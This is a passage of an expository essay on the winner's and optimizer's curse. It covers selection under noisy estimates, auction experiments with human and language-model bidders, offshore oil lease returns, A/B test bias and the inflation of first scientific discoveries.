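The first of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds, because Arbital also warns that a wide search will find any large mistake in the assumed error sizes. Suppose an evaluator believes that all 30 programmes have errors of 50, but one has an error of 500. That programme gets the top score about a third of the time, and when it does, it is worth only about 21 lives. The average true value of the chosen programme therefore drops from 183 to about 130. Splitting the money between the top two programmes would raise that to about 140. If the evaluator was right about the errors, though, splitting would lower the average from 183 to 164, so it is worth doing only as insurance against a mistake in the assumed errors.

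Sometimes the evaluator can sort options into groups but doesn't know which group has the noisier scores. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied employers and colleges that choose among candidates from two groups of equal average quality. If fewer than half of the candidates get in, ranking by raw score favours the group with noisier estimates. If more than half get in, it favours the other group, because noise also produces more very low scores. They proved that accepting the same fraction of each group always gives a higher average quality among those selected than ranking by raw score does.

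When places are scarce, the gain comes from candidates near the cut-off. At a shared cut-off, the last person accepted from the noisy group has a lower expected quality than someone with the same score in the other group, so giving that place to the other group raises the expected quality of those accepted. Moving more places keeps helping until the acceptance rates are equal, and even a little beyond. With titotal's two error sizes and a large pool split evenly between them, taking the top 10 percent by raw score would accept 17 percent of speculative programmes and 3 percent of grounded ones, with an average true value of 86 lives. Taking the top 10 percent of each type would raise the average to 118. Weighting the scores correctly would raise it to 128, but the evaluator would need to know the error sizes.

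Equal selection rates can slightly lower the quality of the final selection when the first stage only produces a shortlist and a later stage reveals everyone's true quality. Emelianov and colleagues found this effect for some intermediate shortlist lengths. A group with noisier scores gains from having more candidates checked, because the later stage removes the mistakes.

*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule designed to do at least as well, on average, as picking at random, without dividing the options into groups. It applies to independent, unbiased scores between 0 and 1. The chooser flips one coin per option, with the score as the chance of heads, and picks at random among the options that came up heads, or among all of them if none did. Suppose that 25 options are worth exactly 0.5 and always score 0.5, while another 25 are worth 0.1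 and score 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. One of the worse options has the highest score 93 percent of the time, so picking the highest score yields about 0.13 on average, compared with 0.30 for a random pick and at least 0.43 for the coin rule.

In exchange for its guarantee, the coin rule gives up some value when the scores are good. If two options are worth 0.9 and 0.8 and the scores are perfectly accurate, the rule yields 0.855 on average, barely more than the 0.85 from a random pick, while taking the higher score yields 0.9.

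## Laboratory experiments with bidders in auctions

Unlike the charity evaluator in the earlier examples, who saw every score before choosing, a bidder in an auction sees only their own estimate and learns how it compares with the others by winning or losing. To avoid overpaying, the bidder has to work out before bidding what winning would imply about their estimate. In experiments since 1983, most beginners have failed to do this, and many people have kept failing after practice.

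### How much to bid for a prize of uncertain value

In a *common-value auction*, the prize is worth the same amount, V, to every bidder, but each bidder has only a private estimate of V when they bid. In a *private-value auction*, each bidder knows exactly what the prize is worth to them, so there is no estimation error.

Suppose that n bidders have independent estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere between V − ε and V + ε. The n estimates divide this range, which is 2ε wide, into n + 1 gaps with an average width of 2ε/(n + 1). The highest estimate lies one gap below the top of the range, so on average it exceeds V by

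ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

On average, the highest estimate is too high by 60 percent of ε with four bidders and 75 percent with seven. All the bidders are estimating the value of the same prize, so the top estimate's lead over the others is entirely error, as it was with the three worthless options. Unlike normally distributed errors, these errors cannot exceed ε, so the average overestimate only approaches ε as the number of bidders grows.

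If people with higher estimates bid more, the person with the highest estimate wins. Someone who wins with an estimate of x should therefore expect the prize to be worth only x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), and will lose money on average by bidding more than this break-even value. In equilibrium, every bidder allows for the winning estimate being too high, and none could do better by bidding differently. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, credit Robert Wilson with first working out this equilibrium in 1977. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber extended the theory in 1982. With the uniform estimates above, the equilibrium bid is close to x − ε unless x is near the bottom of the possible range. Of that discount, ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) corrects the estimate, and the remaining 2ε/(n + 1) is the winner's expected profit.

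For an estimate of $100 and an ε of $12, the figures are:

| Bidders | Correction for winning | Expected value if $100 is the highest estimate | Equilibrium bid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.00 | $96.00 | about $88 | $8.00 |
| 4 | $7.20 | $92.80 | about $88 | $4.80 |
| 7 | $9.00 | $91.00 | about $88 | $3.00 |
| 20 | $10.86 | $89.14 | about $88 | $1.14 |

A bidder who faces more rivals should be more cautious about the estimate but has less room for profit. Here the two effects nearly cancel, so the bidder should bid about the same or slightly less, though many people's instinct is to bid more. Thaler quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell, the oil engineers who described the winner's curse, as saying that someone who wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine, but someone who wins against 50 should feel "ill".

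The rule assumes that bidders know how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that if they don't, winning with a low bid can be good news, an effect they call a "winner's blessing". A low bid wins mostly when there are few rivals, and beating only a few rivals is weak evidence that one's estimate is too high.

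The optimizer's curse can arise without rivals, when one person compares many options, and its correction differs from the one for the winner's curse. As with the drug compounds, an evaluator who knows the prior can ignore the number of options, because the other scores contain no information about the chosen one. In an auction, bidders estimate the value of the same prize, and the winner learns that every rival's estimate was lower, so the correction has to grow with the number of rivals. Comparing more programmes also tends to turn up a better one, whereas extra bidders increase the winner's error without changing the prize.

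### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested the idea on 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four auctions, bidding for the value of 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips valued at four cents each, and 400 small ones valued at two cents each. Every lot was worth $8, but the students did not know this. They wrote down a bid, a best estimate of the value, and a range they were 90 percent sure contained it. The experimenters told them how many people they were bidding against, in groups of 4 to 26.

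The average estimate was only $5.13, which should have protected the winners from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. If the lots had been worth $5.13, as the students believed on average, the loss would have been $4.88. Students who were less sure of their estimates lowered their bids by only three cents for each extra dollar in the width of their range, and the number of rivals had no measurable effect on individual bids. The average winning bid therefore rose by about 18 cents for each additional person in the group.

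A few grossly inflated bids contributed a lot to these averages. The students also had no practice and received no results until the end, so the losses could have been beginners' mistakes that they would stop making after a few bad experiences.

### Repeated auctions with small and large groups

John Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues tested this by running series of auctions. They drew V at random from a known range and gave each bidder an estimate within ε of it. Because they knew V and every estimate, they could calculate how much each winner had overpaid and what the equilibrium bid would have earned, which nobody can do for a real oil tract. Participants started with a cash balance that rose with their profits and fell with their losses, and they had to stop if they went bankrupt. After each auction they saw all the bids, the estimates behind them and the true value.

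Beginners still did badly. In the first nine auctions of 11 such experiments, the winner lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. The losses came from widespread overbidding this time rather than from a few wild bids, since 59 percent of all bids and 82 percent of winning bids were above the break-even value. About 41 percent of the participants went bankrupt.

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) recruited people who had already taken part in at least one experiment of this kind, and varied the number of bidders.

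| Bidders | Average profit | Profit in equilibrium | Winning bids above break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 | 19% |
| 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 | 54% |

The loss in the larger groups is small enough to be due to chance. But from the smaller groups to the larger ones, profit fell almost twice as much as equilibrium profit did, and individuals bid higher when they had more rivals. They had apparently learned how much to bid against two or three people without learning why, so the lesson did not carry over to larger groups.

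A second test made the lowest of the private estimates public. In equilibrium, this should increase the seller's revenue. Each bidder has already marked down their own estimate on the assumption that it is the highest. For most of them it isn't, so the announcement is on average good news and they bid more, which forces the leading bidder to bid more too. In small groups, revenue rose by 38 percent of the predicted amount. In large groups, it fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78, because the likely winners had been too optimistic and the low estimate partly corrected this.

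Bidders get similar information in auctions where the price rises until one bidder remains, because they can see when the others drop out. In one comparison with four inexperienced bidders and an ε of $6, winners lost $2.13 on average with sealed bids and $0.58 with a rising price.

### A version without rivals

The "acquire a company" task, which Samuelson and Bazerman described in 1985, involves the same reasoning with only two players. A company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. The owner knows what the company is worth to them and accepts any offer at least that high. The bidder makes a single offer without knowing the value.

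Most people offer between 50 and 75. They reason that the company is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to them, so an offer in between benefits both. But an owner accepts an offer of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. Such companies are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the bidder, who has paid 60. On average, a bidder whose offer is accepted loses a quarter of the amount offered, so the best offer is zero.

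Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the owner, so each participant played alone. A computer showed 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, then shuffled them and turned them face down. Participants named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Average bids still ranged from 29 to 39 across sessions. Participants made the correct bid of zero between 8 and 40 percent of the time, and more often after detailed instructions with worked examples.

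In a simpler version, half of the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Most participants saw that bidding anything between these values was pointless. That left a choice between bidding zero and bidding 99, which gave an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Between 30 and 59 percent of bids were zero. Charness and Levin then offered 86 other people the same choices as lotteries with the gains, losses and chances written out, and 80 percent chose the safe option.

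### Why people fail to adjust

Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about what they could infer from a future event. Most of the mistakes disappeared when the lotteries removed the need for that reasoning. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, found support for this in a common-value auction with a falling price. They used tasks with coloured cards to measure how well participants revised probabilities and reasoned when no probabilities were involved. Both skills helped people correct for the winner's curse. So did seeing the price fall, which gave bidders a cue that whoever stops it has the highest bid.

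Other economists attribute the mistake to wrong beliefs about other people. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) suppose that bidders correctly predict how often others will make each bid, but underestimate how far those bids depend on what the others know. A fully "cursed" bidder in the company task knows that an offer of B has a B percent chance of success, but expects the company to be worth 75 whatever offer the owner accepts. That bidder maximizes B(75 − B) and offers 37.5. A partly cursed bidder offers something between zero and 37.5. The theory can therefore explain why bids in many auctions lose money but are still closer to equilibrium than to complete naivety. In *Level-k Auctions*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) instead suppose that people differ in how many steps ahead they think, and that each bidder believes the others think one step less.

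The card game is hard to reconcile with either theory, taken literally, because it involves no other person about whom a bidder could have mistaken beliefs. The average bids were close to 37.5, so one might treat the computer as a cursed bidder's opponent. But in the version with two values, a cursed bidder would expect any card to be worth 74.25 and would never pay 99 for it, yet many participants did. Eyster and Rabin have suggested a looser reading, in which people do not look for a link between acceptance and value. This is very close to Charness and Levin's explanation.

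The dispute continued over an auction called the maximal game, in which the prize is worth as much as the highest of the bidders' private signals and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding below one's own signal never helps, since the prize is always worth at least that much. Bidding above it makes sense only if one believes others are bidding too low. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, found widespread overbidding, and about as much of it in versions where mistaken beliefs were unlikely to be the cause. They took this as serious evidence against belief-based theories.

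Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"*, dispute that conclusion. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey ran the game again for *Quantal Response and Nonequilibrium Beliefs Explain Overbidding in Maximum-Value Auctions*. They assumed that people choose better bids more often than worse ones, and that they hold cursed or level-k beliefs. This model fitted their results closely and the earlier data reasonably well. It also predicted almost no difference between the versions, so the similarity that Ivanov and colleagues found is not evidence against it. Beliefs about rivals may contribute to the mistake in auctions, but people also make it in the card game, where such beliefs play no part.

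The thrill of winning might also lead people to overbid. Kagel and Levin write in their survey that an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman ruled this out as the cause. Charness and Levin's results also indicate that it plays only a small role. When they changed the two card values to 20 and 119, a bid of 20 bought a card half the time at no risk, so participants could enjoy winning without overbidding, yet around half of the bids were not 20. Some people did seem to want more action, since they tended to raise their bids after a round without a purchase. This may also be why a fifth of people chose a risky lottery.

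In 1991, Robert Hansen and John Lott suggested that overbidding in the Kagel and Levin experiments might have been rational, because participants could not lose more than their cash balance. Kagel and Levin replied that 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least $4.50, which was enough in simulations to make overbidding unprofitable. The incentive to overbid would also be strongest with few rivals, whereas participants overbid more with many. Barry Lind and Charles Plott nearly eliminated bankruptcy by giving participants a second source of income and having those who still ended in debt work it off. Their experiments largely confirmed the original results.

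### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put five AI language models through auctions modelled on the human experiments and instructed each to maximize its expected profit. In sealed-bid private-value auctions, GPT-5-mini, the one model that reasons at length before answering, deviated from the bids theory prescribes by an average of 1.4 percent or less. In common-value auctions it deviated by 30 percent when the winner paid their own bid and 15 percent when the winner paid the second-highest. The other four models deviated more in both.

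GPT-5-mini's results resemble the human pattern: it handles the strategy well but makes mistakes when winning carries information. However, most models made only about 30 bids in each type of common-value auction. The set-up was also unusual, because the true value always lay between 20 and 29 while estimates could be off by as much as 20. A good bidder would have relied mostly on the known range, so some of the errors may come simply from trusting the estimate too much. The newest of the five models dates from August 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

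### What experience and professional background change

In the card game, the share of correct bids rose only slightly over 30 rounds of practice. Participants tended to lower their bids after buying a card, even when they had made a profit, and to raise them after buying nothing, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Bidders who had been through at least two earlier sessions did much better. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, describe them as having largely overcome the winner's curse. They rarely bid above the break-even value, and announcing information increased the seller's revenue, as theory predicts. They still bid too high to earn the full equilibrium profit. With an ε of $18 and sealed bids, they made about half of it in groups of four and a fifth of it in groups of seven. Some of the improvement may also be due to selection, since bankrupt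 participants had to stop bidding.

Professional experience does not reliably protect bidders from the winner's curse. Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran auctions for supply contracts, in which the lowest bid wins and the risk is underestimating the cost. Construction executives suffered from it much as students did. Glenn Harrison and John List later found that experienced dealers were not very susceptible in roles they knew from their work, but often overbid in unfamiliar ones. Like the people who moved from small groups to large ones, the professionals seem to have learned rules for particular situations, which could protect them at work but not in the laboratory.

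The experiments can't show whether companies overpay. Companies bid much larger sums and can hire advisers, but Kagel and Levin point out that they also get much poorer feedback. A participant in the laboratory learns the true value within minutes, while an oil company may wait years, by which time the people who set the bid may have left their jobs. Company estimates can also change when the bidding rule does. A geologist in Houston told one of the two researchers that geologists at a major oil company, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates after the bidding department cut its bids so far below them that it won very few auctions.

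## Records of oil leases, investment projects and product tests

The US government's sales of offshore oil leases resemble laboratory auctions more closely than any other real auctions do. Companies submit sealed bids for drilling rights, the highest bidder normally wins and pays what it bid, and the government then announces every bid and bidder. When a company loses a tract, a rival usually drills it, so researchers can find out what the losing bid would have bought. They can rarely do this for an investment project that a company turned down.

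### Returns in the Gulf of Mexico

When Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the winner's curse in 1971, they claimed that oil companies had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 than a local credit union would have paid them. In figures that Thaler quotes from their article, the highest bid from a serious competitor was often 5 to 10 times the lowest. At a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, so the winners paid $530 million more than they needed to. That alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, since even a bidder who allows perfectly for the winner's curse has to guess what the others will offer.

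Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen checked the claim in 1983 with 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Thaler reports that they found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. About 62 percent of the leases were dry and another 16 percent produced something but lost money. A high failure rate is acceptable if a few large fields pay for the dry tracts, but the average loss suggests that they did not.

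Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 tracts from the same sales and found an average profit of $1.63 million, in 1972 dollars. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams valued future income. Mead's team discounted it by 12.5 percent a year, without adjusting for inflation, while Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used 5 percent on top of inflation. A dollar earned in the fifteenth year counts as 17 cents at the first rate and 48 cents at the second. The teams also treated oil prices differently. Mead's team counted the price rises of the 1970s, which no bidder could have foreseen, and still found a loss. Whether the industry as a whole overpaid therefore depends heavily on what return one thinks it should have earned.

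### Tracts won and tracts lost

A comparison within each company avoids much of this problem. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated what the companies would have earned if they had won every tract they bid on, at the price they offered. The average was $3.76 million per bid, more than twice the $1.63 million they made on the tracts they won. Part of the gap exists because winning bids were higher than losing ones, but the gap is in the direction the winner's curse predicts.

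Texaco did not fit the pattern. It lost $8.50 million per tract won, and would still have lost $1.18 million per tract if it had won every tract it bid on. Losing the good tracts to rivals can't explain the second loss, and Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau concluded that Texaco consistently overestimated what tracts were worth. Forest, a smaller company, also lost money on the tracts it won, but its bids would have earned $3.81 million each if they had all succeeded. The researchers suspected Forest was just unlucky.

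The researchers then multiplied all of a company's bids by the same number, kept its rivals' bids fixed and looked for the multiplier that would have given the company the most profit. For 12 of the 18 companies and groups, the best multiplier was below one. Standard Oil of California would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting its bids to 30 percent of their actual size. But the researchers tried about 40 multipliers and picked the best with hindsight, so these potential gains are also subject to the optimizer's curse. For a few companies, one or two tracts were enough to change the best multiplier.

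The result most suggestive of overbidding was that companies lost money on average on tracts in unexplored areas that drew seven or more bids. Large groups also overbid in laboratory auctions. However, a company doesn't know how many rivals will bid. If it corrects for the usual number, it corrects too little when many bid and too much when few do, so its profit falls as the number of bidders rises even if its bids are sensible on average.

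To separate these explanations, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, 2003) counted potential bidders instead of actual ones. A large company counted as a potential bidder if it had bid on the tract or on others nearby. Companies had a fair idea who these rivals were because they employed scouts to watch one another's survey work. The sample was 1,260 tracts in unexplored areas, sold between 1954 and 1970, with production figures up to 1991.

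For the 12 largest companies and bidding groups, the researchers compared the average value of all tracts that had received a bid of a given size with the average value of the tracts won at that bid. Because the bid is the same for both groups of tracts, differences in price can't cause a gap between the averages.

| Averages per tract, in millions of 1982 dollars | One to six potential bidders | Seven or more |
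|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Value after drilling costs and royalties | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Value minus highest bid | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Drop in expected value on winning | 2.7 | 6.1 |

Winning was a much stronger sign of having overestimated a lease's value when there were more rivals, as theory predicts. The companies still made a profit in both groups, before subtracting the cost of surveys, and the difference in profit between the groups could be due to chance. They seem to have known about the winner's curse and allowed for it in their bids. Texaco was again an exception.

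The study also tested whether the companies bid the right amount. Suppose a tract is worth v to a bidder, and G(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins. The expected profit is (v − b)·G(b), which is highest when

v = b + G(b)/g(b),

where g(b) is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the bid. If a bid of $2 million wins half the time, and each extra $100,000 adds one percentage point to that chance, the bid makes sense only for a tract worth $7 million. In this way the researchers could work out from each bid what the company must have thought the tract was worth. A slightly higher bid changes the result only if the best rival bid is almost the same, so they compared this figure with the actual value of tracts where the best rival bid was about equal.

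On tracts with seven or more potential bidders, the two figures agreed for most sizes of bid. On tracts with fewer, companies that bid more than about $1 million had overestimated the tracts' value and bid too much. In both groups, the data ruled out a model in which bidders ignore what they can infer from winning.

This assumes that a tract is worth about the same to every company. If some companies could drill more cheaply than others, a similar gap would appear, because a bid based on the bidder's own low costs is more likely to win than one based on a rich deposit that everyone has noticed. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter thought this explanation less likely. The second-highest bid averaged only 56 percent of the highest, and small disagreements about the chance of finding oil could explain that difference.

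Auctions of tracts next to a known deposit provide another test, because a company that already owns a neighbouring tract knows more than its rivals. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied 116 such auctions. Owners of neighbouring tracts won 61 of them and kept 42 percent of the value of the oil and gas after drilling costs. The less informed winners roughly broke even. They faced much the same problem as participants in the "acquire a company" task, but most of those participants lost money.

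### Investment projects

K. C. Brown pointed out in 1974 that revenue forecasts for adopted projects will look overoptimistic even if all the forecasts were fair. This is hard to check against company records, because a company that rejects a factory usually never learns what the factory would have earned. Texaco's results were informative because other companies drilled the tracts it lost.

Suppose one company compares 30 projects whose true values have a standard deviation of $100 million, using forecasts with independent errors of $50 million. As in the charity example, the chosen project will fall short of its forecast by $46 million on average. A second company forecasts perfectly, but its managers add $46 million to every figure. Auditors of finished projects would find the same average shortfall at both companies, although only the second company's forecasts are biased.

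Before building anything, the companies could ask an independent team to forecast the chosen project again without seeing the first forecast. At the first company, the new forecast would be $46 million lower on average. At the second, it would be the same on average if the new team also tended to add $46 million. An audit could also check whether the shortfall grows with the number of projects compared, as it would if it came from selection rather than a fixed exaggeration.

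The two causes are hard to separate because people don't all exaggerate by the same amount. If one division inflates its forecasts by $20 million and another by $80 million, the second will win more of the money. The company is then selecting for exaggeration just as it would select for random error, and a division that wants funding has a reason to exaggerate more. The Houston geologists who raised their estimates after the bidding department cut its bids were responding to a similar incentive. A correction based on last year's shortfall may therefore be too small this year.

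Company takeovers raise the same difficulty. Thaler describes Richard Roll's 1986 evidence that the target company's shareholders gain a good deal while the buyer gains little or nothing. Roll suggested that a buyer makes an offer only when it values the target above the market price. If the market price is about right, most offers come from buyers who have overestimated the target. But managers who knowingly overpaid to run a bigger company would produce much the same results.

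### Product tests

Companies with websites can measure the value of a change far more directly by running an A/B test, in which they show a new feature to a random group of users and compare the results with those of everyone else. They then launch the features that did well and often add up the measured gains to report what a team has achieved. *Winner's Curse: Bias Estimation for Total Effects of Features in Online Controlled Experiments* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses the bias in such totals.

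The feature does not have to beat other features here, only a cut-off. Suppose its true effect is a, the standard error of the measurement is σ, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds c. On average, the test adds an overestimate of

σ·φ((c − a)/σ)

to the company's total, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and a feature that isn't launched adds nothing. With the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, a feature whose true effect is one standard error gets launched only 17 percent of the time. When it does, its measured effect averages 2.5 standard errors, so the company credits it with two and a half times its real value. A feature with a true effect of three standard errors gets launched 85 percent of the time, with an average measured effect of 3.3. Most of the relative exaggeration therefore comes from small effects that barely passed.

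The company doesn't know a, so it has to estimate the bias from the measured effects. It can check the estimate with a holdout, a group of users who receive none of the new features for some months. According to GrowthBook, which sells software for such tests, Airbnb found that the sum of its measured gains was 2 times the gain in the holdout comparison before correction and 1.3 times that gain after correction. If the correction was accurate, selection caused about 70 percent of the excess. Correcting for selection would not remove the rest, which could have come from features that took business from one another or lost their effect over time.

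The correction may also have been too weak. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, Gelman answered a reader who thought the correction didn't look very effective. He recommended a form of shrinkage, a model that estimates all the effects together. One commenter asked why a company would use statistical significance at all to decide which features to launch, when it cares about the size of the gain.

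*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the winners' measured gains are biased upward even with infinitely many tests if each has a limited number of users. A company that compares launch rules by their past returns may therefore choose one whose returns came mainly from noise. Most of this bias disappears if the company splits each test's users in two, chooses winners with one half and measures their gains with the other.

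Even a large product test may be too noisy to measure the outcome that matters most. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) describes eight large tests of popular design ideas, such as rounded buttons and faster pages. The median test had 2.4 million users, which was too few to measure, in a practical length of time, effects on revenue per user or the share of visitors who buy something.

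### Decisions based on a predictive model

Splitting the data works for A/B tests because the average result in each group is an unbiased estimate. It can fail when an organization uses a model to choose each person's treatment, and then uses a model to predict how much better off everyone will be. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from such decisions. All but two used a model's predictions to estimate the gain.

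Many of the papers gave no justification for this. The others typically argued that the model was accurate and stable, that it was flexible enough to represent the truth, that past treatments had been assigned at random, or that separate halves of the data had been used to choose and evaluate treatments. Bastani and colleagues constructed two cases to show that these safeguards are not enough.

The first is a regression model of the wrong form. Suppose that a drug does nothing at a dose of 0, gives a benefit of 1 at a dose of 1, and gives no benefit at a dose of 10. Past patients received 0 or 1 at random, except for one in 10,000 who received 10. A straight line fitted to these results predicts benefits of 0.02, 0.98 and 9.65 at the three doses. It explains 96 percent of the variation in outcomes, because almost nobody received the dose of 10, where its prediction is far off. A planner who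 trusts the line will give everyone a dose of 10 and promise a benefit of 9.65. The actual benefit will be zero, which is worse than the average of 0.5 among past patients.

Splitting the data wouldn't reveal the mistake. The two halves have separate random errors, but with enough patients they produce almost the same line, wrong in the same place. The second model's prediction will therefore be close to the first's.

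A more flexible model could learn that the benefit disappears at high doses. But flexible methods usually include a penalty that pulls predictions toward ordinary values where data are scarce, to avoid fitting noise. In effect, the penalty is shrinkage with a prior that may suit past cases but not rare treatments. A treatment that works badly for a rare kind of patient can then look nearly harmless. This error barely affects accuracy on past data, but a new policy may give the treatment to many such patients. In their second case, Bastani and colleagues proved that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even with all four safeguards in place.

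Bastani and colleagues also tested algorithms like those several countries have used to place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. Researchers had estimated that such algorithms would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues simulated a population that closely resembled the one in an earlier study, except that no assignment of people to cities could do better than chance. That study's algorithm and evaluation method still produced an estimated gain of about 60 percent. Refitting the model on many random resamples of the data also produced large, stable estimated gains.

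The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where there is none, but it does not show that the real algorithms were useless. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams behind two of the refugee studies before publishing it. One team then re-estimated the gains without relying on predicted outcomes and found that they were real.

Such an estimate uses only the people who happened to receive the treatment the policy would have chosen for them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. In the drug example, these are the patients who got a dose of 10, and their results would immediately show the mistake. But only one patient in 10,000 got that dose, so with a small dataset the estimate would be very noisy or impossible to make.

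### Oil companies and laboratory bidders

Kagel and Levin's experienced laboratory bidders had more trouble in large groups than in small ones, whereas the large oil companies overbid mainly on tracts with few potential rivals.

Practice may not explain the difference between the companies and the laboratory participants, even though the companies bid on hundreds of tracts and saw their rivals' bids after each sale. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that tracts with many bidders did worse in the later sales, compared with tracts with few. They suggested that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high returns and then become too aggressive. The companies also chose where to bid and paid for detailed surveys first, whereas the participants got a single number.

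Kagel and Levin nevertheless see striking parallels between laboratory results and the odder findings from real auctions, and they write that most scholars believe the winner's curse exists in both. Some of this disagreement is about the term's meaning, because Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter use "winner's curse" more broadly than Kagel and Levin do, to mean any drop in expected value on winning.

The oil records, unlike the laboratory ones, contain bids but not the estimates behind them, so it is hard to tell an unlucky estimate from a failure to correct for winning. Companies never drilled about 23 percent of the tracts, and Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had to count these as worth nothing. To work out how far companies marked down their estimates, the researchers also had to assume that the estimates were right on average. On that assumption, companies with the same estimate bid somewhat less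 when they had more potential rivals, which is the adjustment that most people in the laboratory failed to make.

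## Replications of first discoveries in genetics and other sciences

Scientists can often repeat a study to check a surprising result, while companies can rarely repeat an investment project. The second study usually finds a smaller effect than the first, partly because researchers and journals pay most attention to statistically significant results, and an estimate is more likely to be significant when its error makes the effect look larger.

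### What a significance threshold does to an estimate

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is zero, this happens in 5 percent of studies. A study's *power* is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real.

The earlier formula for product launches gave the average error per test, counting a feature that failed its test as adding nothing. Someone reading a journal sees only the results that passed, so they need the average among those. Suppose the true effect is a, the standard error is σ, and researchers report an estimate only if it exceeds c. The estimate passes if its error is larger than z = (c − a)/σ standard errors. To find the average error of passing estimates, add up all the errors above z, weighted by how often they occur, and divide by the chance of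 an error above z. For normal errors the weighted sum is φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z, because the slope of the curve at any point t is −t·φ(t). The chance is 1 − Φ(z), the area under the curve beyond z. The average passing estimate is therefore

a + σ·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

The earlier figures for a product feature with a true effect of one standard error came from this calculation. With a cut-off of 1.96, z is 0.96. The height of the curve there is 0.252 and the area beyond it is 0.169, so about 17 percent of estimates pass, and their average error is 0.252/0.169, or 1.49 standard errors. The same applies to a single scientific study if nobody would have heard of it had it failed.

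| True effect (standard errors) | Power | Average significant estimate (standard errors) | Ratio to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 4.1 | 1.0 |

(The figures include results that pass in the wrong direction, and ignore their sign.)

The inflation shrinks as power rises, because a significance threshold that nearly every study passes hardly selects for lucky errors. Researchers can raise power with a larger sample. Quadrupling it halves the standard error, so an effect that equaled one standard error now equals two, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.4. The table also shows that significant estimates from low-powered studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The true effect triples between the top row and the third, but the average significant estimate rises only from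 2.4 to 2.8.

Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, simulated the same effect for medical studies that compare people with and without a disease. Such studies often report an odds ratio, the odds of exposure among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy, so a ratio of 1 means no association. When the true ratio was 1.25, the median significant result was 1.29 with 1,000 people per group, 1.60 with 250 and 2.73 with 50.

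A significance threshold can also make estimates too low, though Ioannidis expects this to be rarer and usually slight. If researchers check a large trial several times and the result becomes significant only at the last check, the earlier estimates were too low to pass the threshold, and they tend to pull the final estimate down. Trials that stop early because of a strong interim result tend to overestimate the effect, and the earlier they stop, the larger the overestimate tends to be.

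### Exaggeration ratios

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the quantity in the last column of the table the exaggeration ratio. They recommend calculating it for individual studies, along with the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. They don't claim to have discovered the inflation, which statisticians had described by 1978. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues wrote about how small samples make neuroscience less reliable.

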